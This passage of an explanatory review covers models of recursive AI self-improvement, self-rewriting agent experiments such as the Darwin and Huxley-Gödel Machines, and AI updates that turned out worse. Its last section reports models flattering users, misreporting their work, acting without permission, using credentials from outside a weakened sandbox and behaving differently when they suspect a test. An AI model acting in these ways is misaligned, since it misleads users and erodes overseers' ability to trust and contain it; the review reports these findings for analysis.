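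Ord notes that this derivation describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, rather than of intelligence, because the AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. The model might understate what could happen, since AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent. But the model also assumes that AI can do every part of the research and that experiments never run short of computing power.

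### The time each round takes

In the equation with A^r, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that this is specific to that equation. If the rate of improvement is A × log A, A grows faster than exponentially but stays finite at every date. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose with the logarithm of A because they learned a little from one another.

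Infinite growth becomes harder still if improvement happens in rounds. An AI cannot benefit from a better successor until someone has designed, trained and tested it. Suppose A still starts at 1 and r is still 1.2, but A rises by 0.1 × A^1.2 once per period instead of continuously. After 50 rounds, A is about 41,000, and it remains finite after any number of rounds.

Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and proves that A can become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period, and the gains add up without limit. The gains do not have to grow from round to round. Rounds that last 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not shorten quickly enough, because their total length has no limit.

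An example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff satisfies both conditions. AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, computers are instead 64 times as fast after four years and about 260,000 times as fast after five. A minimum generation time prevents infinite speed, but it can still allow extremely rapid progress.

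Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. Designing better ways to train a model takes months, and developing new machinery for making chips can take decades. An AI can revise the software around a model in seconds, but this is only a small part of what makes a better researcher. Ord therefore suggests that growth would start out exponential at a human pace, speed up as AI shortens the rounds, settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off. Even a tenfold speed-up without an explosion would bring a decade's progress every year.

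The model in Burtsev's (2026) *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* also includes this delay. It is built around a reproduction number like the one for an infectious disease. This number is the gain in research productivity from an improvement, multiplied by the share of that gain that survives testing and development, and divided by the rate at which further progress becomes harder. If an improvement makes research 12 per cent more productive, three-quarters of that gain reaches the next system, and the next improvement is 10 per cent harder to make, the number is 0.9. The effect of each improvement then fades from one round to the next, whereas it would grow if the number were above 1.

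In this model, spending more on research speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number, so rapid progress is not evidence that improvements are compounding. Progress may also look ordinary when compounding has only just begun. Compounding can end, because the reproduction number falls as ideas become harder to find. While it lasts, the length of each round limits its speed. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and one-year rounds, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most about 50 per cent a year, however much research is done in that year.

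Burtsev also finds that improvements can compound across an industry even when they do not within any single company. If companies learn from one another, an advance at one may help a second, whose advance then helps the first.

### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated whether AI research has reached such a threshold. They look for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. Their condition involves elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

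- the return to research, which is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort
- the response of research effort to AI capability
- the response of AI capability to efficiency.

Efficiency here means how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year. They assume that research effort does too, based on the growth in staff and computing power, so the return to research is 1.

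The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability by combining scores from many tests. Judging from past models, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points, so another point requires about 15 per cent more efficiency. With a return of 1, research effort has to grow as fast as efficiency to maintain the pace of progress. Each point gained therefore has to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent for the next to come as quickly.

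Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual effect by comparing two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and the later Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of this period. In a survey published in April 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold. A gain of 15 per cent per point would have made them roughly ten times as productive.

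The 9 per cent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated, and engineering is only one part of research. The survey was also about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the rise in productivity and the rise in the index do not correspond exactly.

But the effect per point is probably increasing, and the average may not show a recent rise. If each of the first eight points had raised productivity by 3.5 per cent and each of the last eight by 15 per cent, the total gain would still be about fourfold and the average would still be 9 per cent, but AI research would already have reached the threshold.

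The threshold is uncertain too. It would be about 19 per cent if the return to research were 0.83, the estimate for chess, and about 8 per cent if the return were 1.89, the estimate for language models. The 9 per cent estimate would exceed the lower threshold, so the calculation is fairly weak evidence that acceleration was not yet sustaining itself. Ord adds that no measurement of this kind can show whether growth will continue to accelerate, because the elasticities may change as capability rises.

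### Bottlenecks in AI research

Several shortages could weaken the feedback that Cunningham and colleagues describe. If AI is poor at some parts of research, such as choosing which problems to work on, progress would depend on a limited number of people. Good training data might run out. Experiments also need a lot of computing power. According to one estimate, about 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on the final training of its models. Greater intelligence will help less if researchers still have to wait for computing power to test their ideas.

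A bottleneck can also cut an acceleration short. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each account for half of the cost, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper but cannot improve the other. The total cost falls to 50.5 per cent of its original level, so training is less than twice as efficient as before. Further improvements to the first process can save at most another 0.5 per cent of the original cost.

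Some evidence suggests that AI agents soon run out of improvements to make. In an experiment by the research organisation METR, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress almost stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. People working on the same problem spent roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent gain. However, the agents' results come from a single run, and better agents might get further before they stall.

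Many past gains in efficiency also depended on growth in computing power. Hans Gundlach and colleagues examined improvements to language models between 2012 and 2023 that together made training about 6,930 times as efficient. Changes that work much better at large scale account for a factor of about 2,700, and the rest account for a factor of only about 2.6. If computing power stopped growing, similar changes might bring far smaller gains. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have concentrated on methods for large models because they expected more computing power, and that with a fixed amount they might have found better methods for smaller ones.

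The wider economy can strengthen the feedback. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more computers and data to make the next model more capable. Cunningham and colleagues left this loop out of their calculation, partly because it works more slowly. The loop is also easier to interrupt. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

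Acceleration could also be confined to certain skills. AI might become very good at making algorithms more efficient, where a program can check the result, without improving much at work that is hard to score. Research on algorithms would then speed up while most of the economy changed little. This would still meet Good's requirement, which is only that AI be skilled at designing AI, unless designing AI also requires the work that is hard to score.

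### Separate conditions for efficiency and capability

Tadepalli rejects the assumption that a single number can describe AI's contribution to research. In Jones's model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, so some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli considers this implausible and distinguishes progress in capability from progress in efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

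An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly and then has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, AI takes on more and more tasks with the same computing power, so each task gets less of it.

Tadepalli calculates a return for each kind of progress, and both must exceed 1. The return for efficiency is 1.07, because efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year while the number of researchers grew about 2.4-fold. Each doubling of the total research so far therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed.

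Tadepalli derives a return for capability of 3.45 from the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time they take a skilled person. In this calculation, each doubling of that length lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the research work that only people could do before. The calculation counts only progress from better software, because the model holds computing power constant.

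Both estimates are very uncertain, with plausible ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in earlier research. In 49 per cent of them, both returns exceeded 1. That 49 per cent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published estimates. A more reliable finding is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations.

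Efficiency growth is also the largest source of uncertainty. The estimates Tadepalli uses range from about 9 per cent a year to more than a tripling. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations where efficiency grew slowest (the bottom fifth), but in 85 per cent of those where it grew fastest (the top fifth).

These results are consistent with the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, because AI research could be below the threshold now and cross it later. Their figure of 9 per cent is for AI's effect on research so far, with people still doing much of the work. Tadepalli asks whether progress would eventually accelerate if past trends continued and AI took over a growing share of the tasks.

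Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that experiments require, so progress could still slow for lack of it even if both of the model's conditions held. The model also leaves out one way progress might speed up. If AI became better than the best people at choosing research directions, this would appear in the model only as greater efficiency at a task AI could already do.

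## Programs that rewrite themselves

Most estimates of how strongly improvements compound use data from whole industries. A more direct approach is to let a program rewrite its own code and check whether the new version makes better changes than the old one. What the experiment can show depends on which parts the program is allowed to change.

### Eurisko

In 1976 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built a program called AM, which looked for interesting mathematical ideas by following heuristics, or rules of thumb, about what to try next. It made discoveries for a while, then stopped finding new ones. Lenat and Brown say in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM was limited because it couldn't find powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. Lenat's next program, Eurisko, therefore treated heuristics as one more subject to explore, so it could change the rules that guided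 it. Lenat (1983) reported results in eight areas, including naval fleet design and the discovery of heuristics for finding other heuristics.

Eurisko stalled too, and the documented explanation concerns its notation. AM expressed mathematical concepts as short programs in Lisp, which is close to mathematics, so a small change to one concept often produced another meaningful one. In other fields a small change more often produced nonsense, and people had to work out a suitable notation first. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) likewise reports that Lenat's work on Eurisko showed how closely a discovery program's notation must match its meaning. Eurisko could change its heuristics, but it depended on people for much of the notation that made useful changes likely. It had no standard test, so nobody can say how much each round of changes improved it.

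### The Self-Taught Optimizer

A language model has learned from a huge number of human programs, so the changes it suggests are much more likely to make sense. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, used one to build a program that improves itself. They began with a short program called an improver. Given some code and a way to score it, the improver asks a language model for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. The method then has four steps:

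1. The improver works on a simple solution to a test problem, and the score of the resulting solution becomes the improver's own score.
2. The researchers give the improver its own code to improve.
3. The improver asks the language model for new versions of itself, scores each on the test problem and returns the best.
4. The new improver repeats the process on its own code.

In the main test problem, each example was a string of ten 0s and 1s. Its label indicated whether the number of 1s in certain hidden positions was odd or even, but some labels were wrong. The solution had to predict the correct labels of new strings.

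With GPT-4, the average score across five runs rose over the first three rounds. One version from the fourth round also beat the original improver on five other problems. On one logic puzzle it scored 75.1 per cent, compared with the original's 21.2 per cent, but on a scheduling-like assignment problem it gained only 1.5 points. Zelikman and colleagues chose a good version for this comparison, so an average one might have gained less.

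With the weaker GPT-3.5, the average score fell from round to round, and only 12 per cent of the 25 runs produced a gain of at least 3 per cent. GPT-3.5 often had reasonable ideas but implemented them badly. Some of its changes did little harm to a short solution but damaged the improver's own code. Others produced an improver that returned its input unchanged, which ended all progress. The original improver had scored 65 per cent with GPT-3.5 and 61 per cent with GPT-4, so the starting score did not predict which model would improve.

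The language model, the test problem and the limits on computing stayed fixed. Five runs are too few to tell whether GPT-4's gains were growing or shrinking, and progress within a run could reverse. Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver that does better on the test problem is not necessarily better at improving itself.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the change will help. Practical AI systems can't produce such proofs, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests. Its coding agent consisted of a language model and a surrounding program that gave the model tools and instructions. The agent could rewrite the surrounding program but not the model.

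The system ran for 80 rounds and kept an archive of every agent that could still edit code, including those that scored worse than their parents. In each round it picked a parent from the archive. A separate language model read the record of a task on which the parent had failed and suggested one improvement, which the parent then wrote into a copy of its own code. An agent's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to

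1/(1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where s is the share of test tasks it solved and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solves half the tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10, while one that solves 40 per cent and has no children gets 0.27. The system therefore spends time on weaker agents that it has not yet explored.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system on two benchmarks: SWE-bench, which consists of repairs to real software, and Polyglot, which consists of exercises in several programming languages. They also ran versions with a part removed.

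| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, so each agent builds on the latest one | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row is the most useful for judging whether improvements compound. When the starting agent wrote every change, the SWE-bench score rose by 19 points, compared with 30 points in the full system. Almost two-thirds of the gain therefore required no improvement in the agent making the changes. The other 11 points are evidence that better agents made better changes. So is the share of new agents that could still edit code, which was 51.3 per cent in the full system and 32.5 per cent when the starting agent wrote every change.

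The archive mattered even more. Without it, one bad change made every later improvement harder, because the next agent had to build on it.

A full self-modifying run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, or about $730 for each point gained. The simpler method, in which the starting agent wrote every change, cost about $10,000, or about $530 per point. But its gains tapered off quickly, so spending another $12,000 on it might have achieved little.

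The full system was still improving late in the run, though not steadily. Two of the agents in the line leading to the best one, from rounds 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents. The late improvement does not show that progress was accelerating, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have gained more. The starting agent was deliberately simple, and a leading agent designed by people scored 51 per cent on the same SWE-bench tasks, so much of the improvement was catching up with known methods, such as editing a few lines instead of a whole file.

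The best scores are also slightly inflated, because the highest scorer among many agents has usually been lucky. The search used only 50 tasks from Polyglot. On the full benchmark, the best agent solved 30.7 per cent.

The model, the benchmarks and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed. When the researchers then switched to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the finished SWE-bench agent solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks and the starting agent solved 19.0 per cent. The best Polyglot agent, developed with OpenAI's o3-mini, scored only about one point higher than its starting agent when both used a Claude model. So some improvements help many models, while others mainly make up for one model's weaknesses.

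### Scores and descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent with a better coding score is also better at rewriting itself. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption and found that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants become.

They call an agent together with all its descendants a clade, a term from biology. The value they want to know is the score that the best agent in the clade can be expected to reach by the end of the search. They call this clade-metaproductivity. Nobody can observe it in advance, so their program estimates it by dividing the number of tests passed by the whole clade by the number of tests it has taken. In this made-up example, the two measures disagree:

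| | Own tests passed | Descendants' tests passed | Own score | Clade estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 12 of 20 | 24 of 60 | 60% | 45% |
| Agent B | 8 of 20 | 40 of 60 | 40% | 60% |

A search guided by agents' own scores would build on A, and one guided by the clade estimate would build on B. The estimate is an average, but it stands in for the best agent's value. To narrow this difference, the program tests agents that are doing well more often, so they count for more in the average.

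The program also decides at each step whether to create an agent or test an existing one. After N tests, it creates a new agent if it has N^0.6 agents or fewer. After 800 tests it has about 55 agents, with an average of 15 tests each. To choose a parent, it draws a random success rate for each agent from the range that its clade's results make plausible, and picks the agent with the highest rate. Clades with few tests have wide ranges, so their agents are sometimes chosen despite poor early results.

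Wang and colleagues then went through finished searches and compared each agent's predicted value with the score of its best descendant. They did this for their own program, for the Darwin Gödel Machine and for an earlier system called SICA, which always modifies the agent with the best score so far. Agents with more tests count for more in the weighted correlations.

| Search and predictor | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
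|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA, own score | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, own score | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, clade estimate | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

By the weighted figures, an agent's own score accounts for 8 to 20 per cent of the variation in its best descendant's score, while the clade estimate accounts for 61 per cent on SWE-bench and 39 per cent on Polyglot. For this comparison, Wang and colleagues calculated the estimate without the agent's own tests or any of the branch that contained its best descendant, so they were predicting the best branch using only the others.

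The contrast is still less clear than it looks. On SWE-bench, the unweighted correlation for the clade estimate is only slightly higher than those for agents' own scores. Each row also comes from a different search, with different agents. An agent with 30 descendants has more chances to produce a high scorer than one with two, however good either is at rewriting code. An agent's score on a few dozen tests also depends partly on chance, which would weaken the correlation even if coding skill and rewriting skill always went together. The clade estimate is less affected because it pools the results of many agents. So the evidence that measured scores are poor predictors is stronger than the evidence that the two skills are separate.

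The clade estimate is also little help with a new agent, because until the agent has descendants, the estimate is just its own score.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by clade, produced slightly better agents than SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine. All three systems started with the same agent, which solved 24 of 60 SWE-bench tasks, and ran 800 tests. SICA's best agent solved 30 tasks, the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 32 and the Huxley-Gödel Machine's solved 34. SICA ran into repeated errors after 360 tests because its queries became too long for the model. On Polyglot, the starting agent solved 20.3 per cent of the tasks, and the three systems reached 25.4, 27.1 and 30.5 per cent. A lead of two tasks could easily be luck, although the systems ranked in the same order on both benchmarks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also used less than half as much processor time as the Darwin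 Gödel Machine on SWE-bench, partly because it could test and create agents at the same time. The experiments together cost about $5,000.

In a larger run with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench tasks, the score rose from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. This gain of 8.2 points was about half the 16.7 points gained in the smaller run, which used a tenth as many tests. The starting agents and tasks differed, so this is only a rough sign of diminishing returns. The improvement carried over to new problems. On 207 tasks not used in the search, the final agent solved 83, the starting agent 72 and a leading agent designed by people 82, all with the same model. In the conference version of the paper, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) add that the final agent scored 27.0 per cent on a newer benchmark, where the previous best was 24.7.

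Wang and colleagues also prove that knowing every agent's clade-metaproductivity exactly would be enough to reproduce a Gödel machine's choices. They assume that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable and that every change uses the same amount of resources. The proof doesn't apply to the estimate of clade-metaproductivity, which can be wrong.

As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the models, benchmarks and search procedure stayed fixed, but an agent could change how it made rewrites. One agent added a loop meant to diagnose and fix several errors within a single round. Wang and colleagues regard this as self-improvement that nobody had asked for, but some of the code they print only records repairs it "would attempt", without making them.

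### Improving at improving

Several papers from 2026 distinguish between improving at a task and improving at making improvements. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) use "improver" for everything that proposes, tests, selects and applies changes. They warn that a system can keep producing better agents while its improver stays the same, in which case its scores would rise without any compounding.

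In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026), of Google DeepMind, says a system shows recursive gain if the successor it helps to build needs less work for the next improvement of similar size, or achieves a bigger improvement with the same resources. If three equally large improvements take 100, 80 and 64 hours of computing, there is recursive gain because each takes less work than the last. If they take 100, 125 and 156 hours, there is none, even though the scores rise by the same amount. Progress could still speed up in the second case if people added computing power fast enough. For Sunehag, recursive self-improvement requires the gain to continue from one successor to the next.

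The Darwin Gödel Machine partly meets this standard. In the same number of rounds, agents that had improved themselves achieved more than the unchanged starting agent, but they cost more than twice as much. A cleaner test would give the first and last agents the same program to improve and the same budget, then compare the results.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, are more sceptical. They call self-improvement weak if a system gets better at tasks by a fixed method, and strong if the method gets better too. They conclude that most self-improvement loops soon level off and that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong form. Some of their evidence is that models criticising and revising their own answers usually stop improving after a few rounds, which is less relevant to agents that rewrite their code and run outside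 tests. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also suggest that models must be able to simulate their own workings before improvement can sustain itself. This is a hypothesis, and people have improved AI for decades without being able to simulate their own brains.

Newer systems change parts of the process that the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes Group-Evolving Agents, which combines changes from different branches of the family tree, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which develops a reviewer alongside the coding agent. The reviewer gives an early assessment of each Polyglot task before the full test, which remains an outside check. A system described in the University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) judges agents by their descendants, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does, but keeps its evaluators fixed while they score an agent. *Mendel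 Gödel Machine* (2026) compares how agents from different branches handled the same task to find which inherited behaviors helped.

Dream-RSI does almost the reverse of the Darwin Gödel Machine. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), it leaves the coding agent unchanged and improves the policies for choosing what to explore next by testing them in simulations built from earlier searches. These policies are part of the improver, but by Sunehag's standard, a better policy would count as recursive gain only if it also made the next policy easier to improve.

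## New versions that turned out worse

Self-modifying agents can check each rewrite against a fixed set of tests. Companies that update AI products also run tests, but some qualities they want to improve, such as helpfulness and honesty, are hard to score. A change that passes every test can still make a product worse, and millions of people may be using it before anyone notices.

### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

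In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, a chatbot that had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model more sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

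At this stage of training, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

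Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Suppose, for example, that an honest answer normally scores 2 points more than a flattering one, and that each of three changes reduces this lead by 0.8. With any two of the changes, the honest answer still leads by 0.4, but with all three the flattering answer leads by the same amount, so training starts to favour it.

OpenAI also tested the combined model. It did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and released it. Two days after completing the release, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) to limit the harm, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

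The trial users preferred the update, but it failed by OpenAI's own standard. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's published specification for its models has a whole section against sycophancy. Fortune also reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator compared system prompts from before and after the reversal and found differences that might explain the flattery. These differences are weak evidence against OpenAI's explanation, because OpenAI had changed the prompt to reduce the flattery.

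### Three changes that made a coding tool seem lazy

A year later, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had gotten worse. Nolan (2026) reports in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* that Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, examined nearly 7,000 sessions and concluded that the tool no longer thought deeply and had become "lazy". Anthropic's head of Claude Code first pointed to two changes in how much the model reasoned, according to Fortune (2026). After Anthropic investigated further, its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the decline to three changes, including one of those two.

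| Start date (2026) | Change | Purpose | Result | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Shorter waits | Users found the tool less intelligent | 7 April |
| 26 March | Old reasoning deleted after an hour without activity | Faster, cheaper return to a session | A bug kept deleting reasoning at every later turn | 10 April |
| 16 April | Word limits added to the system prompt | Shorter messages | Worse code | 20 April |

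Anthropic knew from its tests that the first change, to medium effort, would give slightly less intelligent results and much shorter waits. It expected users to prefer this, but they did not.

The second change was a programming mistake. The agent kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made earlier choices, so it repeated itself and used tools oddly. The faulty code passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of tests. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause because the fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce.

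The third change passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic then used a broader set of tests, and one of them showed a drop of 3 per cent. Drops this small are easy to miss. Suppose a change lowers an agent's success rate from 50 to 47 per cent, and its developers test the old version on 500 tasks and the new one on another 500. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is about 3.2 points, so the drop would look like noise. With 10,000 tasks for each version, the standard error would be only 0.7 points and the drop would be obvious.

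All three changes were to the software and instructions around the models, and programmers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface saw no decline, so these failures are not evidence that further training made the models worse. But training can create similar pressure. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that human graders tend to reward long answers, which are expensive, so developers push models to be concise. If they push too hard, the models start to do less than users asked.

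Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. This is a small sign that a better model can be better at catching harmful changes, but it concerns only one bug, which Anthropic had already found.

### A more capable model that OpenAI shelved

Tests can also stop a bad version before its release. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) describes the model as better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it did worse than the previous version on two tests of alignment, or how well a model does what people want. It was less honest about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead without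 asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

The two kinds of result may be connected. An agent that can work longer without help has more occasions when it should stop and ask, and training that rewards finished tasks may discourage it from stopping. But Zeff gives no scores, so it is hard to judge how large the decline was or whether greater capability caused it.

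OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but this setback did not end the series. The company could still build on GPT-6 Astra, which it had released earlier the same month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI also found it less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules, and changed which requests it refuses. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra had been much more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, so jailbreak resistance did not improve steadily from version to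 version.

GPT-6.1 Astra was more likely to exceed its permissions than an earlier model, but a newer model can also be far less likely to do so. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a test in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain its models, and checked whether they would use credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of scenarios, and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent.

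Improvements and declines are both harder to measure when a model can detect that it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of such suspicion than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz argues that similar alignment scores from one version to the next may therefore hide a decline. That is possible, but a model can also detect a test and behave the same way outside it. Only evidence from ordinary use could show which is happening.

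### Models trained on their own output

Some kinds of training can make a model worse even when the code has no mistakes. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. When later models saw none of the original text, their perplexity rose from about 20 to 28. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between, so lower is better. Given a passage about medieval buildings, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

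When each model learns from text written by the one before, rare material disappears first. Suppose one passage in 1,000 mentions a certain fact, and each model learns from 1,000 passages. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37 per cent. Once one model has lost the fact, the next cannot recover it. Unlike data poisoning, this requires no attacker.

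The damage depends heavily on throwing the original data away. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of it, performance declined only slightly. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data in each generation with adding new output to everything collected so far. For a simple linear model, they proved that if the first generation's error is E, the error after n generations is

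- n × E if each generation's data replace the last
- (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E if the data accumulate.

After ten generations, the error is 10E in the first case and about 1.55E in the second. With accumulation, it never exceeds about 1.64E, because each new batch is a smaller part of the total. The paper's experiments with language models and with models that generate images and molecules showed the same contrast.

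*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) qualifies this reassurance. It shows, in a simplified setting, that if even 1 per cent of the data is synthetic, adding more data of the same mixture can eventually stop improving the model. This is compatible with the earlier proof, since an error can stay below a ceiling without falling towards zero. The paper also finds that synthetic data can harm larger models more, though beyond a certain size the harm may decrease.

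Checking the output can prevent the decline. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues trained models only on generated answers that passed a check or were the best of several attempts. This worked on a mathematical task and on news summaries. KataGo also learns from its own output, but the rules of Go determine who won each game, so its training data include information that did not come from its network.

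### Training for too long

Training a model for longer on good data can also make it perform worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. One was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After both had been fine-tuned to follow instructions, the version with more training scored over 2 per cent lower on several standard tests, although the extra training had improved the model before fine-tuning.

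Springer and colleagues suggest that long training makes a model's parameters more sensitive to any change. They tested this on smaller models by adding random noise to the parameters, and the same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. This supports a version of the fragility claim, because the models that performed better without noise lost more when it was added. But they added the noise to the parameters, not to the input, so the result does not show that a longer-trained model is easier to mislead.

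The length of training may not be the real cause. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) examined a different disturbance, rounding a model's parameters to save memory. In models with up to 32 billion parameters, the damage from rounding grew mainly when developers lowered the learning rate towards the end of training, largely regardless of the amount of training data. Fine-tuning may differ, but if it follows the same pattern, developers could avoid much of the problem without giving up the extra training. They can also save copies of the model during training, fine-tune several and keep the best.

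### How testing decides whether gains accumulate

A simple calculation shows why keeping the best version matters so much. Suppose that each proposed change to a system has a 60 per cent chance of adding 2 points to its score and a 40 per cent chance of taking away 4. If the developers accept every change, the average result per change is

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4.

Most of the changes are improvements, yet the system loses about 40 points over 100 changes. If tests stop half of the harmful changes and none of the good ones, the average becomes

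0.6 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = +0.4,

and the system gains about 40 points. The developers are no better at inventing improvements in the second case. The whole difference comes from testing.

After ten proposed changes, the system with tests has gained 4 points on average, but it still has about a 24 per cent chance of being worse than at the start. One or two bad releases are therefore weak evidence that a series of improvements is failing.

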